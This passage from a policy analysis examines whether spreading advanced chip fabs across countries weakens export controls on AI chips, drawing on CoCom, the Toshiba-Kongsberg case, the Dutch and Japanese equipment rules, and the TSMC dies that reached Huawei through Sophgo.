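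Removing US technology from chipmaking machines to avoid US law has become much harder. The December 2024 rule covers certain foreign machines that contain any US-origin chip, and it counts chips made on American machines as US-origin. CSIS concludes that this includes effectively every chip in the world. A toolmaker would therefore gain little from a partial redesign, but the rule's breadth also gives governments that resent it a reason to support a complete redesign. China has the strongest reason and is already funding its own machines. The idea that Japanese and Dutch suppliers will also redesign theirs is still mostly a prediction. Such redesigns are unlikely to free any of the fabs planned outside China for around 2030 from US law, but they could matter for fabs that governments plan in the 2030s.

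### What other governments can do

Most allied controls come from international agreements intended to stop the spread of weapons. The main one for dual-use technology, the Wassenaar Arrangement, can add an item only if every member consents, including Russia. Adding an item can take three years, and the arrangement's founding document rules out measures aimed at a single country. Governments that want to act faster have to use national law. The table is based on Allen and Goldston's survey, with India added and later changes in Taiwan, Japan and the EU included.

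| Government | Own list beyond international agreements | List of restricted buyers | End-use rules | Limits on citizens' work | Power over chips made abroad | Used on AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, including chip and AI firms | Weapons; advanced chipmaking in China | Yes, including work for advanced Chinese fabs | Yes, the FDPR | Yes, since 2022 |
| Taiwan | Yes, including chipmaking equipment for China | Yes, including Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 | Weapons | Yes, under separate laws | No | Partly, through the listed buyers |
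| South Korea | Possible since 2024 | Only under UN sanctions | Weapons | Weapons; separate law on exporting core technology | No | Not as of March 2025 |
| Japan | Yes, for chipmaking equipment | Weapons-related buyers | Weapons; wider military rule since October 2025 | Weapons | No | Not as of March 2025 |
| Netherlands | Yes, for chipmaking equipment | No | Weapons, military use, surveillance | Weapons and some military uses | No | Only through the EU list |
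| EU | Members may add items | Only through sanctions | Weapons, military use, surveillance | Weapons and some military uses | No | Some advanced computing chips listed since November 2025 |
| India | No known case for chips | No public list | Weapons | Weapons | No | No known case |

Among US allies, Taiwan has moved closest to the American approach. In March 2025 no ally was known to have restricted sales to specific Chinese chip firms, but in June Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. Taiwanese companies now need government permission to send controlled goods to either firm. The measure covers only listed buyers, so it is not a substitute for a rule on all AI chips going to China.

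The EU has a common export control list, but member states decide on licences and can approve every application they receive. In November 2025 the EU added items that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had failed to agree on, including some advanced computing chips. Whether the new entries cover a particular AI chip depends on its specifications. The Netherlands and Japan can impose their own controls, as they have on chipmaking machines, though both say these controls are not aimed at any one country.

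India takes part in Wassenaar and has laws against helping weapons programmes. It has had little reason to control AI chips because its first large fab will not make them.

All seven could do more than they have. South Korea, for example, amended its law in August 2024 to let it restrict goods based on agreements among smaller groups of countries, but by March 2025 it had not used that power for advanced chips. Allen and Goldston conclude that political will and the capacity to enforce controls matter as much as legal authority.

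Host governments can also use emergency powers outside export law to override a factory's owner, but countries that perform later production steps can retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan, and the Dutch suspended the order in November.

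### The same chip from four factories

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell a restricted AI chip to a Chinese-owned cloud company for its data centre in Malaysia, and the chip ships there from the place where it was made. The table shows which governments could stop the sale. The Dresden case is hypothetical because that plant will run processes no finer than 12 nm.

| Factory | Host government's power | US power |
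|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | Taiwan could list the chip or the buyer | Indirect, through the FDPR |
| TSMC, Arizona | The US already requires a licence | Direct |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | Japan could list the chip | Indirect, through the FDPR |
| TSMC, Dresden | Germany could refuse a licence if the EU or German list covered the chip | Indirect, through the FDPR |

The United States could block the sale in all four cases, and today it is the only government that clearly would. The buyer is in Malaysia, so rules aimed at shipments to China would not cover the sale. The United States looks at the buyer's parent company, but neither Germany nor Japan has a restricted-buyer list designed for commercial AI companies. German officials told CSIS that restrictions on a particular country must be imposed as sanctions, which need the agreement of every EU government.

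Ownership gives Taiwan little say over TSMC's foreign fabs. Taiwan could slow the arrival of newer processes in Arizona by restricting the transfer of manufacturing know-how, since its list of protected technologies includes processes at 14 nm and below. But it has no authority over a finished chip shipped from Phoenix to Malaysia. It has some authority if the die goes to Taiwan for packaging, as Nvidia's Arizona dies still do, because the finished chip is then a Taiwanese export.

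South Korea could withhold memory from a packaging plant, and the Netherlands could withhold machines from a fab. Either measure would affect everything the plant produced, so it would be a clumsy way to stop one sale.

Any government whose licence is required for a sale can block it, so adding another such government can only make the sale easier to stop. Spreading fabs can still weaken this control if a new host obstructs enforcement of US licensing rules. Inspectors tracking chips, however, need the consent of every host. A fab in Japan or Germany could therefore make a full count of chips harder while making little difference to Washington's ability to block sales.

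### What direct authority adds in Arizona

Moving production from Taiwan to Arizona gives the US direct rather than indirect authority over the chips. The government no longer has to show that American technology went into the chips or the machines that made them, because the chips are exported from US territory. Customs officers can hold a shipment, and investigators can search the fab's offices with a warrant. The US would keep this authority even if suppliers stopped using American technology. In an emergency, the Defense Production Act of 1950 would also let the government order a plant to fill certain orders first, which it could not do with a plant in Hsinchu, Taiwan.

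The place of export already affects the chance of getting a licence. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, but only for exports from the United States. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia can qualify with chips made in Taiwan by sending them through the United States first, as its February 2026 licence required. The US government has therefore gained some of the benefits of direct authority over these exports without moving a fab to the United States.

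The US government has also tied the licences to production abroad. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must certify that making the chips for China will not divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world from similar or more advanced chips. TSMC's production plans in Taiwan can therefore affect whether Nvidia gets its licence.

Direct US authority over a fab is most useful in situations that have not yet arisen, such as a dispute with Taipei, a blockade, or other countries building fabs that use no US technology. For ordinary sales today, it adds little to the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). Supply security is a stronger reason to build plants in Arizona.

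### Control through the machines

Spreading fabs across more countries matters less for control as long as only a few companies equip them. The new plants in Arizona, Texas, Kumamoto and Hokkaido all need EUV machines from ASML, and most of the other important tools come from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands could together keep a hostile or uncooperative country from building a leading-edge fab. They could also make an existing fab less productive by withholding the spare parts and repairs its machines regularly need.

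Withholding chipmaking machines or service is a slow and imprecise way to restrict what a fab sells. Withholding a machine does not affect chips the fab has already made, and withholding service reduces output over months. Both measures stop phone and medical chips along with AI chips. They are better suited to controlling which countries can make advanced chips than who may buy a particular shipment.

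Even the few countries that supply chipmaking equipment can disagree about controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that American toolmakers are barred from servicing machines at advanced fabs in China, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. The MATCH Act would close that gap by threatening to use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) if the Dutch and Japanese governments refused to match the American restrictions. If it succeeded, equipment controls would become stronger wherever fabs were located. If it instead persuaded Dutch and Japanese companies to remove American technology from their machines, Washington would lose influence over the machines and, in time, over some of the chips made on them.

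## What happened when several governments had to act together

Washington's allies could legally restrict more sales than they do, so the United States has often had to persuade them or work around them. The record since 1949 partly supports the argument that spreading chip factories would make controls slower and leakier by adding governments to persuade. Controls leaked when one government was careless or reluctant. But Washington itself caused some of the longest delays, and a committee of about fifteen countries restricted sales to the Soviet bloc fairly well for much of the 1960s.

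### CoCom

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan and most NATO countries belonged to it. Delegates met in Paris to agree on secret lists of restricted goods, which covered weapons and civilian products with military uses, such as computers and machine tools.

CoCom rested on a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) explains that every member had to agree before an item went onto a list, and again before one of them could sell a listed item as an exception. Each government then enforced the lists with its own laws, customs officers and police. CoCom could not punish a member that ignored them. In the 1980s it had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

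Joint export controls could penalize a company that followed the rules. In 1976, the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten presses for shaping metal. The US government refused because the presses might help Soviet aircraft makers, then changed its mind when it learned that the Soviets could buy the same thing from France. CoCom still turned the request down because the French had never admitted to selling any. Cyril Bath lost the order, although a French firm had already delivered its presses.

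The United States also weakened CoCom. During the thaw with Moscow in the 1970s, members asked for thousands of exceptions a year, and as Washington asked for more, so did the others. One American exception allowed the sale of precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article comparing CoCom with today's controls on China.

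### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known leak began in 1980, when Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, was looking for machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. A small Japanese trading firm put it in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines for $17.4 million, and Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, agreed to supply the computers that guided them. Each machine was two storeys high and weighed over 220 tonnes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

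CoCom banned the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets machines with nine, but told Japan's trade ministry that they had two and were going to a civilian site in Leningrad. Kongsberg made a matching false statement in Norway. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four more machines, with five axes each, for $10.7 million, and described them as drilling machines.

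Accounts differ on how the sales came to light. Japanese officials said that an employee of the trading firm tried to blackmail the companies and then wrote to CoCom in December 1985, more than four years after the first contracts. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from several clues. The sales became public only in April 1987. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, which is too wide a range to be of much use, but even the lowest figure is about 35 times what Toshiba Machine earned from the two sales.

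The Japanese and Norwegian governments issued licences for machines they believed to be harmless, and they had few people to check. Japan had 34 inspectors for CoCom goods and Norway had six licensing officials, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. Despite their size, the machines passed customs because the paperwork matched the licences. A new host country with a small licensing office could be deceived in the same way.

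The affair also provides the best evidence that involving more governments causes leaks, since each extra country with its own toolmaker gave the Soviets another seller and gave the other sellers an excuse to sell. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Toshiba Machine had turned the Soviet buyers down until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. Norwegian police investigating Kongsberg's other customers found that firms in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. The Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that, of the countries involved, only West Germany had responded to Norway's requests for help with the investigation.

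Japan and Norway fixed some of these problems. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, lengthened the maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway shut Kongsberg's trading company and proposed a stricter law. A year later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported that Japanese enforcement had become significantly tighter. Japan made its reforms under heavy pressure, including a bill in the US Congress to ban all Toshiba imports for at least two years.

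Historians disagree about whether CoCom succeeded. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that it worked for practical purposes, although officials complained throughout that it didn't. *Hard Then, Harder Now* is less favorable, citing a US Defense Department calculation that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The Defense Department had an interest in stressing the threat, but the calculation drew on documents from a Soviet defector. The Soviet Union struggled to use the technology it acquired because its factories were bad at absorbing and spreading new methods. Chinese factories are much better at this, so a leak of the same size would probably help China more.

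CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s but leaked badly in the 1970s and early 1980s. It had about fifteen members in both periods, so its size does not explain the decline. Its members no longer agreed on how dangerous the trade was, while the United States wanted longer lists of controlled goods. By the 1980s, Washington was insisting on controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

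### Why Wassenaar is slow

CoCom's members closed it in 1994, and in 1996 a looser group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took its place. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia, India and South Africa. Its common list covers weapons, as well as technologies with both civilian and military uses, but each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Members mainly exchange information about their exports.

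Wassenaar kept CoCom's consensus rule. Members usually get one chance a year to add items, so a single objection can delay an item by at least another year. Governments then have to write each agreed change into their own law, and an addition can take three years even without objections. Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips roughly every year or two, so an entry that described the best chips when it was proposed could be out of date by the time it took effect.

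The larger problem is that Wassenaar's members have no common adversary. CoCom's members were allies restricting sales to countries outside the group, and Wassenaar's founders were thinking of countries such as Iran and North Korea. But Russia is a member, and as its relations with the West have worsened, it has blocked updates to the control list and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. Wassenaar sets most countries' lists, yet neither China nor Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, is a member.

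Some governments now work around Russia by informally agreeing to control the same items and putting those controls into national law, which Allen and Goldston call "Wassenaar minus one". The EU's additions of November 2025 partly followed this approach. Bypassing one hostile member helps much more than working in a smaller group would, because the other 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement include most of the countries that plan to host advanced fabs.

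### Japan's chemicals and South Korea

In July 2019 Japan took South Korea off its list of trusted trading partners and began requiring an individual licence for each export of several chemicals that South Korean chip and display makers needed. These included hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to clean and etch wafers, and fluorinated polyimide, a display material. Japan made most of the world's supply of some of these chemicals, so its government alone controlled a chokepoint. The controls still leaked because Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries.

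This case is relevant to chipmakers that already have fabs in several countries, though it provides no evidence about slow negotiations because Japan had no partner to persuade. A chemical company can set up a new production line fairly quickly, but a leading-edge fab takes years to build, so a chipmaker with all its fabs in one country can't escape that country's controls by moving production. Spreading fabs across countries before a dispute removes that barrier. For AI chips, the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) largely restores it, as long as Washington wants the same restriction.

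### The Dutch and Japanese equipment rules

The US controls of October 2022 stopped American toolmakers from supplying China's advanced fabs, but those fabs could still buy from ASML in the Netherlands or from Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan, so Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales too. According to Asia Financial's *Dutch Restrict Chip Exports Amid US Push to Tighten China Curbs*, both agreed in principle late in 2022. They announced their plans in March 2023. Japan's licence rule for 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July, about nine and a half months after the American controls, and the Dutch rule took effect on 1 September, about eleven months after them.

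Chinese chipmakers used the time to stock up. China imported $2.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2022 and $5 billion in the same months of 2023, an increase of 72%, according to a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data that Allen and Goldston cite. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the increase would have happened without the deadline, because Chinese firms were also building many fabs for older chips. But buyers had known for months that the rules were coming, and the timing makes it very likely that they rushed to buy before the deadline.

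The delay probably mattered less than the narrowness of the rules. On the day the Dutch published theirs, ASML said it did not need to change its financial forecast. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that Chinese firms accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, when the Dutch controls had been in force for months. By one estimate, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 deep ultraviolet machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Most of those machines were therefore added after the new rules, and many were probably models the rules still allowed.

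The allied rules also differed from the American ones on licensing and maintenance. US officials generally presumed they would refuse a licence for restricted chips, but Japan did not start from that presumption. In 2025 the Trump administration asked both allied governments to stop their companies from maintaining machines in China, but both still allowed it in 2026.

By contrast, the Dutch government has refused since 2019 to let ASML sell EUV machines to China, and ASML has never shipped one there. The United States had to persuade the Dutch government first, but a control that depends on one company and one willing government can be very tight.

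### South Korean memory

The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China without waiting for another government to act. Its October 2022 controls covered logic chips but not HBM, so Chinese firms could still buy very large quantities to use with AI processors designed by Huawei and others. South Korea, which makes most of the world's HBM, did not restrict these sales either. In December 2024, the United States extended its foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to cover HBM made in South Korea.

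This avoided the delay of the Dutch and Japanese rules, since South Korea did not have to pass any rules of its own. By then the leak had lasted 26 months. Most of the blame belongs to the United States, which had not restricted memory from its own company, Micron, either.

### Too many governments or too little will

The table compares how long it took to close four gaps in the October 2022 controls. In the last two cases the United States could have acted without an ally's agreement.

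| Gap | Who had to act | Time to a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese chipmaking equipment | Japan | About 9.5 months |
| Dutch chipmaking equipment | Netherlands | About 11 months |
| Slightly weaker Nvidia chips made for China | United States | About 12 months |
| HBM | United States | About 26 months |

The allies were no slower than the United States. The comparison is rough, because the United States may have held back some of its 2024 rules while it negotiated with allies, and officials needed time to notice how companies were adapting. But it is hard to conclude from these figures that involving a second or third government was the main cause of delay.

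Japan and the Netherlands also had the legal power to act from the start. Japan used a 1949 law, and the Dutch used an existing EU provision that lets member states control goods for public security reasons. Allen and Goldston leave open whether the hesitation came from weak political will or poor American diplomacy. An article from the MIT Center for International Studies counts the 2023 rules, particularly Japan's, as a success for cooperation. That is fair, since neither country had restricted chip equipment so broadly before.

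The number of supplier countries affects governments' willingness to act together, though. With suppliers in two countries, each government has to worry that its own firms will lose business to the other's. The French sales raised that worry at Toshiba Machine, and American toolmakers now make the same complaint about ASML and Tokyo Electron. A country makes control harder when its companies can replace another country's supplier. A TSMC fab in Japan therefore adds little difficulty, because it adds no new seller. Rapidus would add one, and so would any future foundry in a country unwilling to follow American rules.

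### Retaliation against a host country

Governments are reluctant to cooperate partly because China can punish them for it. When the Netherlands moved towards the American position on chip equipment, China's ambassador, Tan Jian, warned that China "won't just swallow this". *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that cooperating is less attractive for America's partners than for America, because they have less at stake in the military rivalry and more in trade with China. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share of Tokyo Electron's.

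The pressure can come quickly, as it did in the Nexperia dispute of 2025. China blocked exports from the company's Dongguan plant within days of the Dutch order, and carmakers outside China soon warned that they would run short of its simple chips.

Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, concludes that controls imposed by one country leave its allies to cope on their own. The case only partly resembles AI chip controls. The Dutch were trying to control a company inside their borders, not to stop a sale to China, and Beijing applied pressure through a packaging plant on its own territory. China packages almost none of the AI chips that TSMC makes. But it refines most of the world's rare earths and several other minerals that chip and car makers need, so it could put similar pressure on a new host through other industries.

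The United States has so far done little to share the burden when China puts pressure on its allies. *From CoCom to Collapse* (SAIS Observer, 2026) finds that Washington usually responds with criticism and a new cooperation scheme, and rarely retaliates against China. A small country deciding whether to restrict sales from a TSMC fab would have to expect a similar response.

A single powerful government can also give way. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip and American chip-design software. By August it had allowed sales of both again, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. Concentrating production in one country would therefore still leave control open to Chinese pressure. Beijing would have only one government to press, and a concession by that government would affect nearly the whole supply.

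When several countries host fabs, pressure on one host can open a gap only if the other hosts' controls and the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR) do not cover it. China would therefore gain more by persuading a host to forbid companies to comply with American licences than by persuading it to drop its own export controls. China has more reason to try this if more fabs are in places that trade heavily with it.

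### The MATCH Act's deadline

The latest American attempt to align allies is the MATCH Act, which was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

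The bill would ban sales to China of the deep ultraviolet machines that SMIC uses for its 7 nm chips. It would also name SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese firms in law, so that later presidents could not quietly drop the restrictions on them. An earlier version would have stopped ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China altogether, but negotiators softened this in the December version, which would let ASML apply for US permission.

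The bill calls for talks with allies first and compels them through US law if the talks fail. The April text gave officials 60 days to list the equipment, followed by 150 days for talks, about seven months in all. By December, Hindustan Times was reporting that allies would have eight months.

The Dutch government objects more to having a US chip export law make its decisions than to the law's aim. The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* reported that Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, went to Washington in June 2026 to warn against "cooperation by force". On the same trip he signed the Dutch membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that coordinate their AI supply chains. Japan and South Korea had already joined, and Taiwan supports the group but hasn't signed.

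Another bill, the STRIDE Act, would direct the US Secretary of State to work out shared objectives with allies for controls on equipment, design software, chemicals and skilled workers. An article in Just Security calls this a path to a "CoCom 2.0". A House committee has approved the bill. Allies who helped write the rules would have more reason to enforce them, but CoCom's members also wrote their rules together, and some still failed to enforce the control lists they had agreed to.

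Compulsion also has limits. ChinaTalk points out that the engineers who maintain ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China are mostly Chinese, and that Chinese companies could hire them and make some of the spare parts. According to the brokerage Bernstein, Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Stricter rules would probably speed this up, whichever government imposed them.

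An eight-month deadline starting in October 2022 would have expired in early June 2023, before either ally's controls took effect and just before the two months in which China bought $5 billion of equipment. Chinese chipmakers would probably have got fewer machines that summer. But the United States would have been imposing its own law on two governments that had already agreed to act, and it would have needed their customs officers to enforce it.

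## How control through TSMC has worked in practice

Washington needed other governments to close the gaps in its rules on chipmaking equipment, but it has mostly needed only TSMC's compliance to keep the company's chips from a buyer. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, telecoms equipment and AI processors, is the best test of this control. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei within four months in 2020. But Huawei obtained millions of TSMC-made dies in 2023 and 2024, which came to light only when a private laboratory took apart one of Huawei's processors.

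### The 2020 cut-off

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC kept making Huawei's chips for another year. The listing covered foreign-made goods only if controlled American content made up more than a quarter of their value, and TSMC judged that its chips fell below that share. On 15 May 2020 BIS changed the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to cover chips that foundries in any country made to Huawei's designs on American equipment. TSMC took no new Huawei orders after that. BIS gave foundries 120 days to ship wafers already in production, and TSMC's deliveries ended in mid-September.

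Huawei brought in about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, second only to Apple. TSMC hardly suffered from losing Huawei's orders, since other designers wanted the capacity, and its revenue in dollars grew by about a quarter in 2021. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% that year, and its consumer business shrank by half. Huawei had no other foundry to turn to, because Samsung also used American machines and SMIC couldn't yet make chips as dense as TSMC's in volume.

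The effects wore off slowly. In early 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see who made the parts, opened a new Huawei laptop and found a 5 nm processor that TSMC had made before the 2020 deadline. By then Huawei was also selling a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC, released in August 2023. So the rule kept newly made chips of that class out of Huawei's phones for about three years. It also gave SMIC a large customer that had no other supplier. SMIC was working on 7 nm anyway, so it is hard to know how much this sped it up.

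### TSMC dies in Huawei's AI processors

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's main AI processors, and found a TSMC logic die inside. TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and says it supplied "millions" of dies, in a letter quoted in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026).

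Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025 that government sources put the total number of dies above two million, and Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, put it at nearly three million. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, joins two such dies, so two to three million would be enough for about 1 to 1.5 million processors, minus those that fail in packaging. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI processors that year. His figure was at the low end of estimates, but even at three times that rate, the TSMC dies would equal about two years of Huawei's production.

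They may also have made China's chip industry look more capable than it was. In December 2025 Moolenaar wrote to the commerce secretary that, on the available evidence, Huawei's flagship chip was made in Taiwan and South Korea (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025).

Concentrating production at TSMC helped the US government respond more than it helped identify the buyer. An inspector checking TSMC's output in 2023 would have counted these dies correctly but attributed them to Sophgo. After TechInsights showed where the dies went, the government had only one foundry to deal with. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nm and below to customers in China, and in January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity List.

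No penalty against TSMC is publicly known. A July 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites an April 2025 Reuters report that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. The maximum fine is twice the value of the sales involved, and Applied Materials paid that maximum, according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026). A $1 billion fine would imply sales of at least $500 million and would equal only about 4% of TSMC's revenue for one quarter of 2025.

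The United States could in theory threaten a much heavier penalty, cutting TSMC off from American machines and spare parts, but the threat is barely credible because carrying it out would also stop production for Nvidia, Apple and AMD. Depending on a single supplier makes it easy for a government to give that supplier instructions, but it also limits how severely the government can punish it. In any case, no public evidence suggests that TSMC knew where Sophgo's dies were going.

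### Checking a foundry's customers

BIS responded to the Sophgo case with what is usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which covers what foundries must know about their customers. It gave its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries had relied heavily on what designers told them about a chip's performance. Contracts could bar a foundry from studying a customer's design file, which is a poor guide to performance anyway. Some foundries also never see the finished product, because another company packages it.

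The rule requires a foundry to presume that a logic die made on an advanced process is a restricted AI chip and needs a licence to go anywhere in the world. The presumption does not apply if BIS has approved the designer, if the designer meets BIS's criteria for "authorized" status, or if an approved packaging company confirms what the finished chip is. Foundries must also report sales to newer customers to BIS. BIS based the rule on facts a foundry can check for itself, such as the manufacturing process it used, rather than on claims about performance.

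This kind of check suits a concentrated industry, because a few foundries and packaging companies can vet nearly every designer of advanced chips. A newcomer such as Rapidus would have to build its own vetting process, with less experience and a greater need for orders.

Warren argues that BIS then accidentally disabled the foundry rule. The rule listed ways to avoid a worldwide licence requirement, but that requirement came from the AI diffusion rule. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, the foundry rule lost the requirement it depended on. Moolenaar, a Republican, wrote more cautiously that the announcement had created ambiguity, and that many companies still acted as if they needed the licences. BIS seems to have regarded the foundry rule as still in force, because *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*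 (2026) gave designers until the end of 2026 to apply for approval.

Selling restricted chips to a known Huawei front stayed illegal, and nobody has shown that a foundry supplied another front during this period. Warren cites press reports that some chips may have reached China through the gap, but the number is unknown. BIS closed the gap in November 2026, after about 18 months. A foundry now needs a licence to ship an advanced AI chip to any destination if BIS has neither approved nor authorized the chip's designer, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TSMC's market share was as large as ever during those 18 months, but the check on its customers became doubtful because of how American officials had linked two regulations.

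### American policy since January 2025

The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, was the most ambitious attempt so far to use control of AI chips. It extended licence requirements to most of the world. BIS would normally approve sales to a country until they reached a fixed allocation and refuse them after that, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Eighteen close allies were exempt. Most other countries, including Switzerland, Poland and Israel, were limited to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100 chips through 2027. The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

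| Date | US decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues the diffusion rule | Most countries face a future limit on AI chips |
| April 2025 | Trump administration requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Sales of the H20 to China stop |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the diffusion rule | The country limits never apply |
| July 2025 | Administration agrees to allow the H20 again | China regains access to a weaker chip |
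| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the H200 | Approved Chinese buyers can seek a much stronger chip |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and adds five countries | Chinese firms lose much of their access to AI chips abroad |

Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) noted that Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the earlier limits. Eight months after stopping H20 sales to China, the US government agreed to let China buy a chip with more than six times the H20's processing performance. Chipmaking had not changed in between, but Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the sales, and Trump had met Xi Jinping.

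Besides requiring tests on American soil, BIS capped a company's H200 shipments to China at half of what it had sold in the United States and made buyers screen anyone using the chips remotely. By May 2026 the US government had approved 272,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Eastland and Ford point out in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent, which was cleared to buy 150,000 of them, had been on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military since January 2025. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

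*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible. Sales of H200s and related chips then reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to use Chinese processors, had not let them in, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. American policy still allowed H200 sales in late 2026. The administration never agreed to allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported.

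The day before Nvidia's announcement, BIS released a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips in somebody else's data centre. Suppliers now need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give companies based in or owned from China more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS had earlier told companies that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

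Such restrictions cost the seller little when chips are scarce. An investment bank forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Other customers had likewise taken up Huawei's share of TSMC's capacity after 2020. Nvidia and TSMC would have much more reason to resist if supply exceeded demand.

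Within two years, Washington has planned to ration chips among friendly countries, blocked sales to China, and then allowed them in return for a 25% tariff. It has also eased enforcement to keep relations with Beijing calm. Legis1, a legislative news service, reported in July 2026 that BIS had added no companies to the Entity List for eight months, while a trade truce with Beijing was in force. Researchers who want to keep production concentrated for the sake of AI safety can't assume that whoever controls the chips will use that control for safety.

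### Taiwan's own controls

Most of the production is in Taiwan, which has used its own authority sparingly. In June 2025 it listed Huawei and SMIC along with about 600 other organisations, many of them in Russia, Iran and Pakistan. The listing came eight months after the Sophgo discovery and probably changed little for TSMC, which US law already barred from supplying Huawei. Its main value is that Taiwanese prosecutors no longer depend on US law if a local company breaks the ban, and that the ban would remain if US policy changed.

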